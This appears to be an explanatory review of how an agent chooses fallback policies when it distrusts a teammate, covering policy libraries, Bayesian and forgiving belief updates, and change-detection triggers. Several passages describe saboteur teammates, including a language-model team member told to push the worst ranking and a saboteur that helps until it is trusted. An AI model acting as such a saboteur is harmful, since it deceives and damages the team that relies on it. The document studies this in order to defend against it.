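# Switching to fallback policies that do not depend on a distrusted teammate

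## Why an agent may need to stop relying on a teammate

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation. In a team of robots or software agents, a fallback policy is one that an agent keeps in reserve for when it can no longer rely on a teammate. The agent may have a policy for each kind of teammate it expects to meet, plus one that works without the teammate's help. While the teammate does its part, the agent uses a policy that takes advantage of that help. It switches to the fallback once it judges the teammate unreliable, compromised or hostile. The need to switch arises for vehicles that share sensor data, for policies learned by trial and error, and for teams of language-model agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the actions and writes the messages.

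Throughout, "the agent" means the team member whose policy a designer controls, and "the teammate" means the other member, whose behaviour is outside the designer's control.

### Shared payoffs and unfamiliar partners

A task is strictly cooperative when every member of the team receives the same payoff. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard formal model of such tasks. At each step, every member picks an action from its own policy, based on what it has observed and done so far. The combined actions change the state of the world, and the team receives one reward, r = R(s, a), where s is the state and a lists everyone's actions. The members try to maximise the expected sum of these rewards, with later rewards counting somewhat less.

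Let σ be the teammate's fixed policy, and let u(π, σ) be the expected payoff when the agent plays π. A best response to σ is any π that maximizes u(π, σ). If the agent knew σ, it would face an ordinary single-agent problem with the teammate as part of the environment, but it usually does not know σ.

Ad hoc teamwork is the study of how to cooperate with teammates without having trained together or agreed on conventions. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed this problem as a challenge to the field in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. They give the example of a cyclist who falls badly in a park in a foreign country, where several strangers with no common language rush to help. Rescue robots from different makers would be in much the same position after an earthquake. For the simplest case, a teammate with a fixed strategy, they advise learning the strategy and playing the best response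 to it. For the general case, they suggest a toolbox with a tool for each class of teammate and a method for recognising the class. This is already the idea of a policy library.

Research on ad hoc teamwork assumed for years that teammates share the agent's goals. Stone and colleagues call the goals of strangers in a park who all want to save a cyclist "perfectly aligned". Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues state the assumption most explicitly in *Making Friends on the Fly*. The agent can assume that its teammates pursue the same goals, whereas in game-theoretic settings it would have to consider how opponents might exploit it. They note that in soccer, one can usually assume that a teammate will not deliberately shoot at the wrong goal. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) list shared goals as one of three assumptions that define the problem, along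 with no prior coordination and no control over teammates. Members may have private objectives, such as a striker's bonus for goals, provided these do not conflict with the common task.

Assuming that a teammate is trying to achieve the shared goal helps an agent adapt, because it can treat odd moves as clues to the teammate's style. This assumption also shaped how researchers test agents. In the procedure that Stone and colleagues propose, the tester draws only teams that reach a minimum expected score, then replaces one member with the agent under test. The tests therefore never include a teammate that keeps every team it joins below that minimum.

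In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) considered what happens when a team includes an adversary, and found only one earlier paper on the subject. They pointed out that an adversary might secretly control one of the agent's partners, and that the agent might have to treat an adversary differently from a low-skilled partner. They also noted that researchers had not defined success for a group that some members will probably try to subvert. Their short workshop paper sets out these problems but reports no experiments.

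Later work has only partly closed the gap. *ROTATE* (2025), a method that generates practice teammates for the agent, still assumes that the teammates in the final evaluation act in good faith, and it constrains the generator so that it does not produce saboteurs. One reason for the constraint is that an agent whose teammate keeps the reward low whatever it does may never learn the coordination that a competent partner would reward. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) does prepare the agent for a worst case, but that case is an unfavourable mix of partners, not a single partner that deliberately works against the agent.

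### Unskilled, faulty and hostile teammates

An unskilled teammate wants the team to succeed but performs poorly. Stone and colleagues describe a game in which a teacher and a learner take turns pulling the arms of a slot machine. The teacher knows what every arm pays on average. The learner cannot pull the best arm, and it chooses whichever of its own arms has paid best so far. The teacher has to choose between pulling the best arm and pulling a worse one whose result would give the learner useful information. The right response to low skill can therefore be to teach the teammate and rely on it more later.

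A teammate can become faulty when a sensor sticks or a program crashes, and its actions then no longer serve any goal. Li and colleagues model such a teammate as acting at random. Random errors can cause serious harm, but they are not timed to do the most damage.

A hostile teammate, or saboteur, seeks out the behaviour that does the most harm. Li and colleagues prove that a most harmful adversary exists for any fixed policies the other members follow. Because the others' policies are fixed, they are part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker faces an ordinary learning problem with the sign of the reward reversed. It can therefore tailor its behaviour to the agent's policy, including any rule the agent has for deciding whom to trust. Engineers use the term Byzantine agent for a member that may behave in any way while appearing to function, which covers both random faults and deliberate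 attacks. The model of Li and colleagues allows at most one attacker per episode and assumes that a member that starts out cooperative stays cooperative, so it does not cover a teammate that turns hostile partway through.

A teammate that helps one time in ten adds the same amount to the next round's payoff whether it is clumsy, broken or malicious. The cause matters for what the agent should do afterwards. It should teach a clumsy teammate, wait for a broken one to be repaired, and withdraw from a malicious one and stop believing its messages.

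A teammate can also be useless because it is pursuing something else. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) built a small grid in which two agents earn a reward of 1 by meeting in a corner that both value, while the centre tile gives a reward of 0.2 to an agent that goes there alone. When the two had no valued corner in common, the centre was the only sensible destination. Agents trained with every learning method still went to the corners some of the time, and those trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, chose the centre in fewer than 30% of cases. The agents had met such teammates in training but had not reliably learned when to give up on them.

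A saboteur does not always hurt a team's results. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams of language models ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the Moon or at sea, and one member was instructed to push the worst possible ranking. The teams' results hardly suffered. The paper's suggested explanation is that these teams seek consensus, which dilutes extreme contributions, including those of real experts. This is somewhat reassuring for a group, but much less so for an agent that needs its only partner's help at a particular moment.

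### Three ways of depending on a teammate

The agent may need the teammate's actions, use the teammate's messages or sensor data, and be exposed to the teammate's interference. A fallback can remove one of these and leave the others.

A teammate's actions may be merely helpful or essential to the task. Stone and colleagues contrast foraging, where a teammate helps but is not essential, with pushing heavy boxes, where one robot alone makes no progress. Zhang and Kambhampati (2014), in *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, formalized the distinction by defining a task as requiring cooperation if it has a solution but no single agent can solve it. Deciding whether a given task requires cooperation is computationally intractable in general, though they identify conditions that can make cooperation necessary and show that one agent suffices when none of them holds.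 If the task does require cooperation, no fallback will let the agent complete it alone, and the designer can only limit the damage, for instance by having the agent park the vehicle or save the work. The team's score is a poor guide to how much its members depend on each other. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) cites experiments in which teams with similar task rewards had substantially different levels of interdependence, especially where cooperation was optional.

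An agent can depend just as strictly on a teammate's information. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, Huang, Zhang et al. (2026) gave a language-model agent 1,000 decision problems that required facts from several teammates' private records. A program checked that the answer could not be derived if any necessary teammate's facts were missing. The researchers then made one teammate unreliable, though never deceptive. In one version, its first reply was about the wrong context, such as an April clearance when the question concerned March. In another, it overlooked the first request and sent nothing.

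With reliable colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.7% of the problems correctly and Claude Opus 5 answered 96.7%. Silence from colleagues lowered these figures only slightly, to 97.4% and 95.8%. The reply from the wrong context lowered Claude Opus 5 to 90.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol to 45.8%. The difference was largely due to whether the model asked again, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 46.6% of these cases and Claude Opus 5 in 90.8%. A plausible wrong message is harder to notice than a missing one, because the agent must first suspect that something is wrong. The agent could not work alone here, because it needed its colleagues' records to solve the problem.

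Even when an agent needs nothing from a teammate, the teammate can still interfere with its work, because both act in the same world. This interference can be unintentional, so an agent can have good reason to work alone even when no teammate is a saboteur. Barrett and colleagues mention rescue robots that get in each other's way without meaning to. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports similar interference between programming agents that edit the same code one after the other. When their requirements contradicted each other, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of handoffs, and joint success was 26%. When the requirements were complementary, these figures were 5% and 55%. In the transcripts, agents often seemed to mistake a teammate's edits for failed attempts at their own assignment and replaced them. In *CooperBench*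 (2026), a set of over 600 programming tasks for pairs, the success rate was on average 30% lower when two agents split the work than when one agent did both halves.

An agent that distrusts a teammate can easily remove the wrong dependence. A drone that ignores a suspect partner's position reports can still collide with that partner. A programming agent that writes a whole feature itself no longer needs the teammate's contribution, but a teammate with write access can still delete the result. Working in a private copy of the code would prevent this but would not provide a missing module that only the teammate can supply. The fault may also remain after the agent stops relying on the teammate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents built on the same base model may fail together, although evidence of this from deployed systems is still limited.

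### A running example

A small game lets us calculate the trade-off exactly. In each round, the agent plays Joint or Solo. Joint gives the team a reward of 10 if the teammate helps and 0 if it does not. Solo always gives 4. The teammate is one of two types. A type is a hypothesis about a teammate's behavior that is precise enough to predict its actions. A reliable teammate helps in 95% of rounds, and a saboteur helps in 10%. The agent must play Joint to find out whether the teammate would help in that round.

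| Expected payoff per round | Joint | Solo |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable teammate | 9.5 | 4 |
| Saboteur | 1 | 4 |
| Teammate that never helps | 0 | 4 |

The best response to a reliable teammate is Joint, and the best response to a saboteur is Solo. An agent that is unsure which one it has needs the overall chance of help, p. Joint then pays 10p on average, which beats 4 when p exceeds 0.4. Let b be the agent's belief, as a probability, that the teammate is reliable. Then

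p = 0.95b + 0.10(1 − b) = 0.10 + 0.85b,

and p exceeds 0.4 exactly when b exceeds 0.30/0.85, or about 0.353.

So the agent should keep playing Joint even when it thinks the teammate is more likely than not a saboteur. At b = 0.4, for instance, Joint still averages 4.4 points. The threshold is below one half because playing Solo with a reliable teammate gives up 5.5 points a round, while playing Joint with a saboteur loses only 3. These losses again put the threshold at 3/(3 + 5.5), or 0.353, for a single round. If many rounds lie ahead and the teammate's type stays fixed, the agent has reason to try Joint at somewhat lower values of b too, since playing Joint also gives it information about the teammate.

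All this supposes that the agent has a belief worth acting on, which it would have to build up from the teammate's past behaviour. A more cautious designer may not want to rely on any such belief. The maximin policy is the one with the best worst-case payoff, and that payoff is its security value:

security value = max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ).

Joint has its lowest payoff, 0, with a teammate that never helps. Solo has a payoff of 4 with any teammate. Mixing the two is no better, because an agent that plays Joint with probability q has an expected payoff of only 4(1 − q) with a teammate that never helps, which is highest at q = 0. Solo is therefore the maximin policy, and the security value of the game is 4. The same definition applies to larger tasks, but finding a maximin policy for them requires special algorithms.

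The guarantee depends on the assumption that the teammate cannot affect Solo's payoff. The game models the agent's reliance on the teammate's actions, but not messages or interference. If a saboteur could also spoil half of what the agent produces alone, Solo would still be the maximin policy, but its security value would fall to 2.

An agent that plays Solo also learns nothing about the teammate, a drawback that the payoffs do not show. Suppose a reliable teammate has an unlucky run and the agent's belief drops to 0.2. The agent switches to Solo and gets no new evidence to correct the mistake, so it gives up 5.5 points in every round. The only way to learn more in this game is to play Joint, but at that belief the agent would expect to lose 1.3 points by trying it for a single round.

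## Policy libraries: matching a stored policy to the teammate

An agent in the Joint-or-Solo game can choose well once it has a good estimate of b, its belief that the teammate is reliable, and type-based methods provide that estimate. A designer specifies a set of teammate types or learns them from past teammates, and the agent compares each type's predictions with what the current teammate does. It then plans a response to the types whose predictions have been accurate, or follows the stored policy paired with the most accurate type.

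### From observed actions to a belief

Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) describes this approach in general terms. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) shows when HBA's beliefs become correct. In HBA, a type is a program that takes the history of play and returns a probability for each of the teammate's possible next actions. Because the input is the whole history, a type can describe a teammate that learns or one that changes its behavior after a certain event.

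The agent starts with a prior probability P(θ) for each type θ. After a history H in which the teammate has taken actions a₁ to aₜ, the belief is

Pr(θ | H) ∝ P(θ) × π(a₁ | θ) × π(a₂ | θ) × … × π(aₜ | θ),

where π(aₖ | θ) is the probability that θ gave to the teammate's k-th action, in light of everything before it. The symbol ∝ means that the agent divides each result by the sum over all types, so that the beliefs add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule. To choose its own action x, the agent computes

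E(x | H) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H) Σ_a π(a | θ) [r(x, a) + γV(H, x, a)]

and takes the action with the highest result. Here r(x, a) is the immediate reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. V is the most the agent can expect from the next step onwards, after it has updated its beliefs on what x and a revealed.

Including V lets the agent count the benefit of learning about its teammate. If b has fallen to 1/3 and one round is left, Joint yields 3.8 on average and Solo yields 4, so the agent should play Solo. With two rounds left, playing Solo twice yields 8, while playing Joint first and repeating it only if the teammate helps yields about 9.4 on average. HBA finds such plans without a separate rule for exploring. But its computation grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead, so practical versions stop at a fixed depth or sample possible futures.

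Albrecht and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions of future play eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the teammate keeps the same type throughout, the library contains that type, and the prior gives every type some probability. They also assume that the agent sees every action the teammate takes. An agent playing Solo sees none of these actions, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will recover from a mistaken switch.

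An agent that predicts its teammate accurately may not learn the teammate's type either. In one of their examples, the teammate plays C as long as the agent does. Once the agent plays D, the teammate switches permanently to D, with probability 0.1 if it is one type and 0.5 if it is the other. An agent that keeps playing C predicts the teammate perfectly but never learns its type. The same problem arises with a saboteur that behaves exactly like a reliable teammate until it attacks, because nothing it does before then changes the odds that it is a saboteur.

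The prior can matter long after the agent has identified the teammate. Albrecht and colleagues tested ten ways of setting it on 78 small two-player games. The library held ten types, always including the other player's true type. HBA often identified that type within three to five rounds, and usually in under 20. The choice of prior still affected long-run payoffs, because it changed the agent's opening moves and the other player reacted to them. Some types in these tests play their maximin strategy forever once the agent deviates from an expected sequence, so a single early experiment can end cooperation.

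If the library lacks the teammate's true type, the harm depends on which actions the wrong types lead the agent to take. Albrecht and colleagues consider a teammate that alternates between L and R, starting with L, and an agent that finishes its task as soon as it picks the same action as the teammate. One library contains two types, one that always plays R and one that repeats L, R, R. Each type is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict R in the second round, so the agent finishes by then. If the library's only type plays R, L, R, L, the agent picks the wrong action every time while continuing to predict success.

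### A more forgiving update

Bayes' rule is harsh on approximate models. If a type gives an action zero probability and the teammate takes that action, the type is out for good, however well it predicted everything else. A poor model that spreads its probability evenly over all actions survives. Barrett and colleagues designed PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation) for libraries in which every model is probably somewhat wrong. It uses the polynomial weights algorithm, which lowers weights more gradually:

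loss = 1 − P(action | model)

new weight = old weight × (1 − η · loss)

The agent then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The parameter η is at most 0.5, so a single observation can cut a model's weight by at most half before rescaling.

The difference is large in the Joint-or-Solo game. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 9:1 that the teammate is reliable, and the teammate then fails to help. A reliable teammate fails with probability 0.05 and a saboteur with probability 0.90, so Bayes' rule divides the odds by 18, to 1:2. With η = 0.5, the forgiving update multiplies the reliable type's weight by 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525 and the saboteur's by 1 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, so the odds fall only to 55% of their starting value, or about 5:1.

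| Failures in a row | Odds of reliable, Bayes' rule | Odds of reliable, forgiving update (η = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 : 1 | 9 : 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 : 1 | 4.97 : 1 |
| 2 | 0.03 : 1 | 2.75 : 1 |
| 3 | 0.002 : 1 | 1.52 : 1 |
| 4 | 0.0001 : 1 | 0.84 : 1 |
| 5 | 0.000005 : 1 | 0.46 : 1 |

The single-round threshold of b = 0.353 corresponds to odds of about 0.55:1. Under Bayes' rule, b falls below this threshold after one failure, and under the forgiving update it does so after five. With η = 0.1, the value Barrett and colleagues used for robot soccer, the forgiving update would take 32 failures.

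Protection against wrong models therefore slows down distrust. The team gets 0 instead of Solo's 4 in each of the four extra failed rounds, a loss of 16 points. In return, the agent has fewer false alarms. A reliable teammate fails in the first round 5% of the time, and an agent that uses Bayes' rule and looks only one round ahead then abandons it for good. The chance that a reliable teammate fails five times in a row is about one in three million. If the figures of 95% and 10% are exactly right, Bayes' rule makes the best use of the evidence and the forgiving update wastes some of it. A designer who has only guessed those figures has more reason to use the forgiving update.

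Barrett and colleagues state that the weights converge on the true model whenever the library contains it. This can fail when the teammate's actions are partly random and η is small. For example, suppose a teammate helps in 60% of rounds, and the library contains one model that predicts exactly this rate and another that predicts help every time. Over ten typical rounds, with six successes and four failures, η = 0.1 multiplies the correct model's weight by 0.61 and the other's by 0.66. The overconfident model's weight therefore keeps growing relative to the correct model's, whereas under Bayes' rule it would drop to zero at the first failure.

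### Learning the library from past teams

PLASTIC-Model, one of two versions of PLASTIC, learns to predict each past teammate and plans its own response during play. In the experiments, the agent watched each kind of past teammate for 50,000 steps and learned a decision tree that predicts that teammate's next move from the positions of everyone on the grid. With a new teammate, the agent updates the weights of these trees and simulates many possible continuations. Each simulation uses one tree, drawn at random in proportion to its weight, so a tree with a weight of 0.2 is used in about a fifth of the simulations.

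Such planning is too slow or too inaccurate in a task like soccer, where positions and movements vary continuously. PLASTIC-Policy therefore learns the responses in advance. The agent plays 100,000 short games with each past team and uses fitted Q iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to learn a policy for that team. It also keeps a record of each situation and what followed.

These records let the agent score how similar a new team is to an old one. When play moves from one situation to the next, the agent finds the most similar starting situation in the old team's records and looks up what happened next. It compares the two outcomes feature by feature, treating each difference as random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. It then multiplies the resulting probabilities to estimate how likely the old team was to act as the new one just did. The agent uses this estimate as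 P(action | model) in the forgiving update and follows the policy stored for the past team with the highest weight.

Following the most probable team's policy ignores how much a mistake loses. In the Joint-or-Solo game, such an agent would drop Joint as soon as b fell below 0.5, although Joint still earns more than Solo on average down to 0.353. The agent could also choose Joint too readily. If a failed attempt at Joint lost the team 10 points instead of earning 0, the agent should play Joint only when b is above 0.71, but this rule would have it play Joint at 0.6. PLASTIC-Model avoids the problem because its simulations weigh the payoffs under every model.

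Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC-Model in a pursuit game in which four predators on a 20-by-20 grid must surround a randomly moving prey. The agent took one place on teams that 29 students had written for a class, without designing them for unfamiliar partners. Its library held only four hand-written models, none of which matched these teams. It still averaged 13.36 captures in 500 steps, about a third more than the 9.97 averaged when the fourth predator behaved like its teammates. With models learned from the other 28 students' teams, the agent did only slightly worse than when it knew the current team's program. Results improved further when it could watch the new team for 100 steps beforehand and combine those observations with its records of past teams, and even 10 steps were enough to build a useful model.

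The soccer experiments used attackers and defenders in a simulator from RoboCup, an international robot-soccer competition. The PLASTIC-Policy agent joined one of seven teams, six of them from the 2013 competition. It had a policy for each team but did not know which one it had joined. With one teammate against two defenders, it gave the correct team the highest weight 90% of the time after five short games, and its scoring rate soon matched that of an agent that knew the team from the start. A single policy trained on data from all seven teams scored in 38.2% of games. An agent that chose among the seven policies by their results alone needed about 1,750 games to match that rate and about 10,000 to reach 41.8%. It learned slowly because it got only one noisy result from each game, whereas PLASTIC-Policy learned from every movement.

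An earlier account of these experiments, *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015), also reports how the teams did without the agent. They scored in 19.0% of games when one of two attackers was missing, and in 29.0% when one of four was missing. In the larger game, PLASTIC-Policy again came to match the agent that knew its team. All these teammates were trying to score, though, so the results measure how well the agent recognises styles of cooperation, not how quickly it would recognise a teammate that was trying to lose.

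### Adding expert advice

An agent can also choose among stored policies without modelling the teammate. Expert algorithms try each policy and favour those with the highest average payoff. Past payoffs can mislead when the other player reacts to the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the other player cooperates only after the agent has cooperated four times in a row. An agent that tries cooperating for a round or two sees no benefit and settles on defecting, which gives a lower payoff in the long run. HBA would find the better policy if its library contained this type of player and it planned far enough ahead. If every type in the library gave zero probability to something the other player did, all the beliefs would be zero before rescaling, and HBA would play at random.

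Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *E-HBA*, combined the two approaches. Their method gives each expert the score

(1 − C) × average past payoff + C × average payoff predicted from the types,

where C is a measure of confidence between 0 and 1. For each past step, the agent divides the probability that a type gave to the observed action by the highest probability it gave to any action. It averages this ratio over the types, weighted by belief, and then over all steps. In the Joint-or-Solo game with b = 0.9, a failure in the first round gives C = 0.9 × (0.05/0.95) + 0.1 × (0.90/0.90), or about 0.15. The agent would then rely mostly on the payoffs it had actually received.

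Albrecht and colleagues added E-HBA to several well-known expert algorithms and ran them on the same set of 78 games. E-HBA could improve payoffs significantly when the library contained the other player's type or a similar one, and made little difference otherwise. The combination is attractive for an agent with a fallback because a run of failed rounds lowers Joint's average payoff, so the agent can switch to Solo even if no type in its library explains the failures.

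### Using every stored policy at once

Nigam, Parikh and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Coordination in Ad Hoc Teams with Generalized Policy Improvement*, dropped the recognition step altogether. Their method, GPAT, trains one policy with each past team and learns a value Qᵢ(s, a) for taking action a in situation s and following policy i afterwards. With a new teammate, the agent looks up every action under every stored policy and takes the one with the highest value anywhere:

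chosen action = argmax over a of max over i of Qᵢ(s, a).

The agent can therefore use one policy for part of a task and another for the rest. When only the reward changes between tasks, this rule performs at least as well as every policy in the library. A new teammate changes how the world responds to the agent's actions, so that guarantee no longer holds.

To reduce the resulting errors, GPAT learns its values from difference rewards. An agent's difference reward is the team's reward minus what the team would have earned on average if the agent had acted at random. In the Joint-or-Solo game, Joint earns 10 when the teammate helps, and a random choice between Joint and Solo would have averaged 7, so Joint's difference reward is 3. This is meant to give the agent less credit for what its old teammates did, since a new teammate may not do the same.

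Nigam and colleagues tested GPAT in a foraging game, where two agents collect objects of three colours, and in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen. They compared it with the best single policy in the library, which stands in for a type-based method that has correctly identified the teammate, and with one policy trained on all past teams.

| Average team return | Foraging, library covers all needed skills | Foraging, needed skill missing | Overcooked |
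|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained with the new teammate | 8.08 | 8.09 | 608 |
| GPAT | 7.64 | 5.64 | 218 |
| Best single stored policy | 6.24 | 6.24 | 10 |
| One policy trained on all past teams | 6.59 | 6.57 | 33 |

When the library covered all the skills, one stored policy collected red objects and another collected orange ones. The new teammate wanted only yellow, so the agent had to collect both red and orange. GPAT's return came close to that of an agent trained with that teammate, but fell to 6.63 without difference rewards. When the agent needed to collect yellow objects, which neither stored policy did, GPAT did worse than following the better of the two policies. In Overcooked, GPAT did much better than the alternatives but reached only 36% of what training with the teammate achieved.

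GPAT is poorly suited to distrusted teammates because it ignores who the teammate is. Suppose its library holds one entry learned with the reliable teammate and one learned with the saboteur. If we count difference rewards for a single round, the reliable entry gives Joint a value of 2.75 and the saboteur entry gives Solo a value of 1.5. GPAT picks the higher value, so it plays Joint in every round, even with a saboteur. Adding a fallback to the library does not help if the selection rule always picks the entry with the highest estimated value.

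### Missing entries: a saboteur, and "none of these"

HBA can accommodate a saboteur type because it allows any behaviour that a program can describe. As a loose precedent, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2014) mention in *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* that they had used randomly changing types to model defective agents. PLASTIC, by contrast, assumes shared goals, and GPAT's experiments used teammates with different preferences for parts of a common task.

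A saboteur type needs predictions of the saboteur's actions, which are hard to specify because the most harmful behaviour depends on the agent's own policy. A designer could train a saboteur against the current library by reversing the sign of the reward, then record its behaviour and learn a model from the recordings. PLASTIC-Policy would need something like 100,000 recorded games, so the sabotage would have to be simulated. Adding the new entry to the library changes the agent's behaviour, and a saboteur trained against the new behaviour may not resemble the recorded one. Several saboteur types, trained at different stages, would cover more cases, but not all.

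The designer must also choose a prior for sabotage. With starting odds of 99:1 instead of 9:1 that the teammate is reliable, the agent needs two failures in a row under Bayes' rule and nine under the forgiving update with η = 0.5. The sabotage entry also needs a response. A best response to the recorded saboteur could fail against a different one, so a fallback whose payoff does not depend on the teammate is safer where one exists. The pursuit game has no such fallback. Barrett and colleagues found that the team never caught the prey if one predator stood still, so correctly identifying such a teammate would not help the agent catch it.

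An entry for "none of these" addresses a different weakness. Beliefs add up to 1, so the least bad type can end up with nearly all the weight even when it fits poorly. If a teammate helps in 45% of rounds, Joint would yield 4.5 on average, more than Solo. But under Bayes' rule, the agent becomes increasingly confident that a teammate who helps in fewer than about 56% of rounds is the saboteur, which helps in 10%, and it settles on Solo. The forgiving update with η = 0.5 lowers that threshold to about 51%, so the agent would still settle on Solo with this teammate.

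The new entry must assign probabilities to actions, or the agent cannot compare it with the others. Equal probabilities for all actions are the obvious choice, and in this game they would fit the 45% teammate better than either existing type. But HBA would then plan as if the teammate helped half the time, so the entry would no longer represent ignorance. A cautious designer would have to attach the fallback to this entry by hand. In E-HBA, the entry would also distort the confidence measure. A type that assigns equal probabilities to all actions always scores a ratio of 1, so C would approach 1 as the agent came to believe that it could not predict the teammate.

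Albrecht and colleagues suggest including a model that learns the teammate's behaviour during play. In the Joint-or-Solo game, this could be a running estimate of how often the teammate helps. The estimate would eventually settle near 45% and keep the agent on Joint, unless the agent switched to Solo first and stopped collecting data.

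## When to switch: detecting that a teammate has changed or fits no known type

The methods for choosing from a policy library work best when the teammate's type stays fixed. But a teammate can become unreliable partway through a task, for instance when a sensor fails or an attacker takes over its software. The agent then needs a trigger, a test whose outcome makes it switch. Triggers can fail through detection delay, the time between the teammate becoming unreliable and the agent switching, or through false alarms, in which the agent switches away from a reliable teammate.

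### Old evidence slows the switch

Suppose the agent in the Joint-or-Solo game starts with odds of 9:1 that its teammate is reliable, and the teammate helps in the first ten rounds. A reliable teammate is 9.5 times as likely to help as a saboteur, so Bayes' rule raises the odds to 9 × 9.5¹⁰, or about 54 billion to 1. The teammate then turns into a saboteur. Each failure divides the odds by 18, and the agent stops relying on the teammate once the odds fall below 0.55:1, which takes nine failures in a row. Without the ten good rounds, one failure would have been enough, and after 100 good rounds it would take 79.

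This calculation is correct for a teammate whose type never changes, but an agent that allows for change should never become so confident. If it assumes a 1% chance before each round that a reliable teammate is no longer reliable, its odds that the teammate is reliable never exceed 99:1 at the start of a round. Starting from 99:1, two failures in a row lower the odds to about 5:1 and then to about 0.3:1, and the agent switches. A designer can get nearly the same effect by capping the odds at 99:1.

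The cap trades detection delay against false alarms:

| Cap on the odds | Failures in a row needed to switch, starting at the cap | Average rounds before a reliable teammate causes a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 1 | 20 |
| 99:1 | 2 | 420 |
| 999:1 | 3 | about 8,000 |

Raising the cap tenfold adds one failed round, a loss of 4 points, each time a teammate turns bad, but it makes false alarms about twenty times rarer. A cap of 99:1 may suit a task of 50 rounds, but over 1,000 rounds the agent would abandon a reliable teammate about nine times in ten.

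DiGiovanni (2021) notes that in some games, an agent's losses grow in proportion to the length of play if it fails to adapt to another player's changes. A saboteur can also deliberately delay this adaptation by helping until the agent trusts it.

### Finding the moment of change

An agent can also look for the change itself and discard earlier evidence. *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents* (Ravula, Alkoby and Stone, 2019) does this with a method called ConvCPD. In its test, two predators on a grid had to capture one of six stationary prey together, and they failed if they locked onto different ones. The teammate's type was the prey it was heading for, which could change along the way.

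At each step, the agent calculates the probability of the teammate's action under each type. It puts the values from a window of recent steps in a grid, with one row per type and one column per step. High values stay in one row while the teammate's type is constant and move to another row when it changes. The agent looks for this shift using a convolutional neural network, a kind of program widely used to recognise images. With six types, the network has 31 possible outputs, one for no change and 30 for changes from one type to another. When the output is a change, the agent assumes it happened in the middle of the window and restarts its belief about the teammate's type from that point.

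After training on 10,000 simulated examples, the network classified 88% of cases correctly with a window of 20 steps. Accuracy fell to 72% with 16 steps, 53% with 14 and 22% with 10. With windows of 14 or 10 steps, the team took longer to finish than if the agent had ignored possible changes. These short windows also slowed the team when the teammate never changed, because the agent threw away good evidence after each false detection. With an unchanging teammate, an agent using the 20-step window did about as well as one that ignored changes.

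With the best setting, the agent learns of a change about ten steps late because it places the change in the middle of the window. In the Joint-or-Solo game, ten rounds of Joint with a saboteur would lose 30 points on average compared with Solo, so capped odds would be the better choice there. A single failure is strong evidence in that game, but on the grid the agent needs a longer record, because a teammate may make the same moves for many steps whichever of two neighbouring prey it is heading for. ConvCPD also requires the teammate's new type to be in the library, so it could not recognise an unfamiliar form of sabotage.

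### Falling rewards and wrong predictions

An agent that cannot interpret its teammate's actions may still notice that its rewards have changed. *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) uses this signal in BPR+, an extension of Bayesian policy reuse. BPR+ was developed for opponents, but the calculation is the same for a teammate. The agent has a record of the rewards to expect when each of its stored policies is paired with each known strategy of the other player. It uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the other player's strategy from the rewards it receives, and adds a small constant to stop any belief from falling to zero. The constant has a similar purpose to the cap on the odds.

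BPR+ also has a test for unknown strategies. For each known strategy, the agent averages how probable its recent rewards were under that strategy. If every average stays below a threshold for a set number of rounds, the agent concludes that it has met a new strategy. It then explores, for example by acting at random, learns a model of the other player, and stores a best response in its library. The method assumes that the other player does not change again during this learning phase. An agent with a fallback could use the same test but switch to the fallback instead, since exploring at random with a saboteur could be harmful.

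Rewards are an indirect signal because they may fall when the task becomes harder, and in a task like soccer they may arrive long after the action that mattered. The survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a successor, DPN-BPR+, that uses both the rewards and the other player's behaviour. But *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) showed in experiments that a neural version of BPR+ that considered only fixed strategies could not properly identify an opponent that was itself reasoning about the agent.

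*Detecting Switches Against Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) presents DriftER, which looks for wrong predictions instead. The agent learns a model of the other player, predicts the next state at every step, and records whether it was right. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for its error rate and signals a change when the upper end of the interval has risen n times in a row. The upper end generally rises after a wrong prediction and falls after a correct one, so the agent in effect waits for n wrong predictions in a row.

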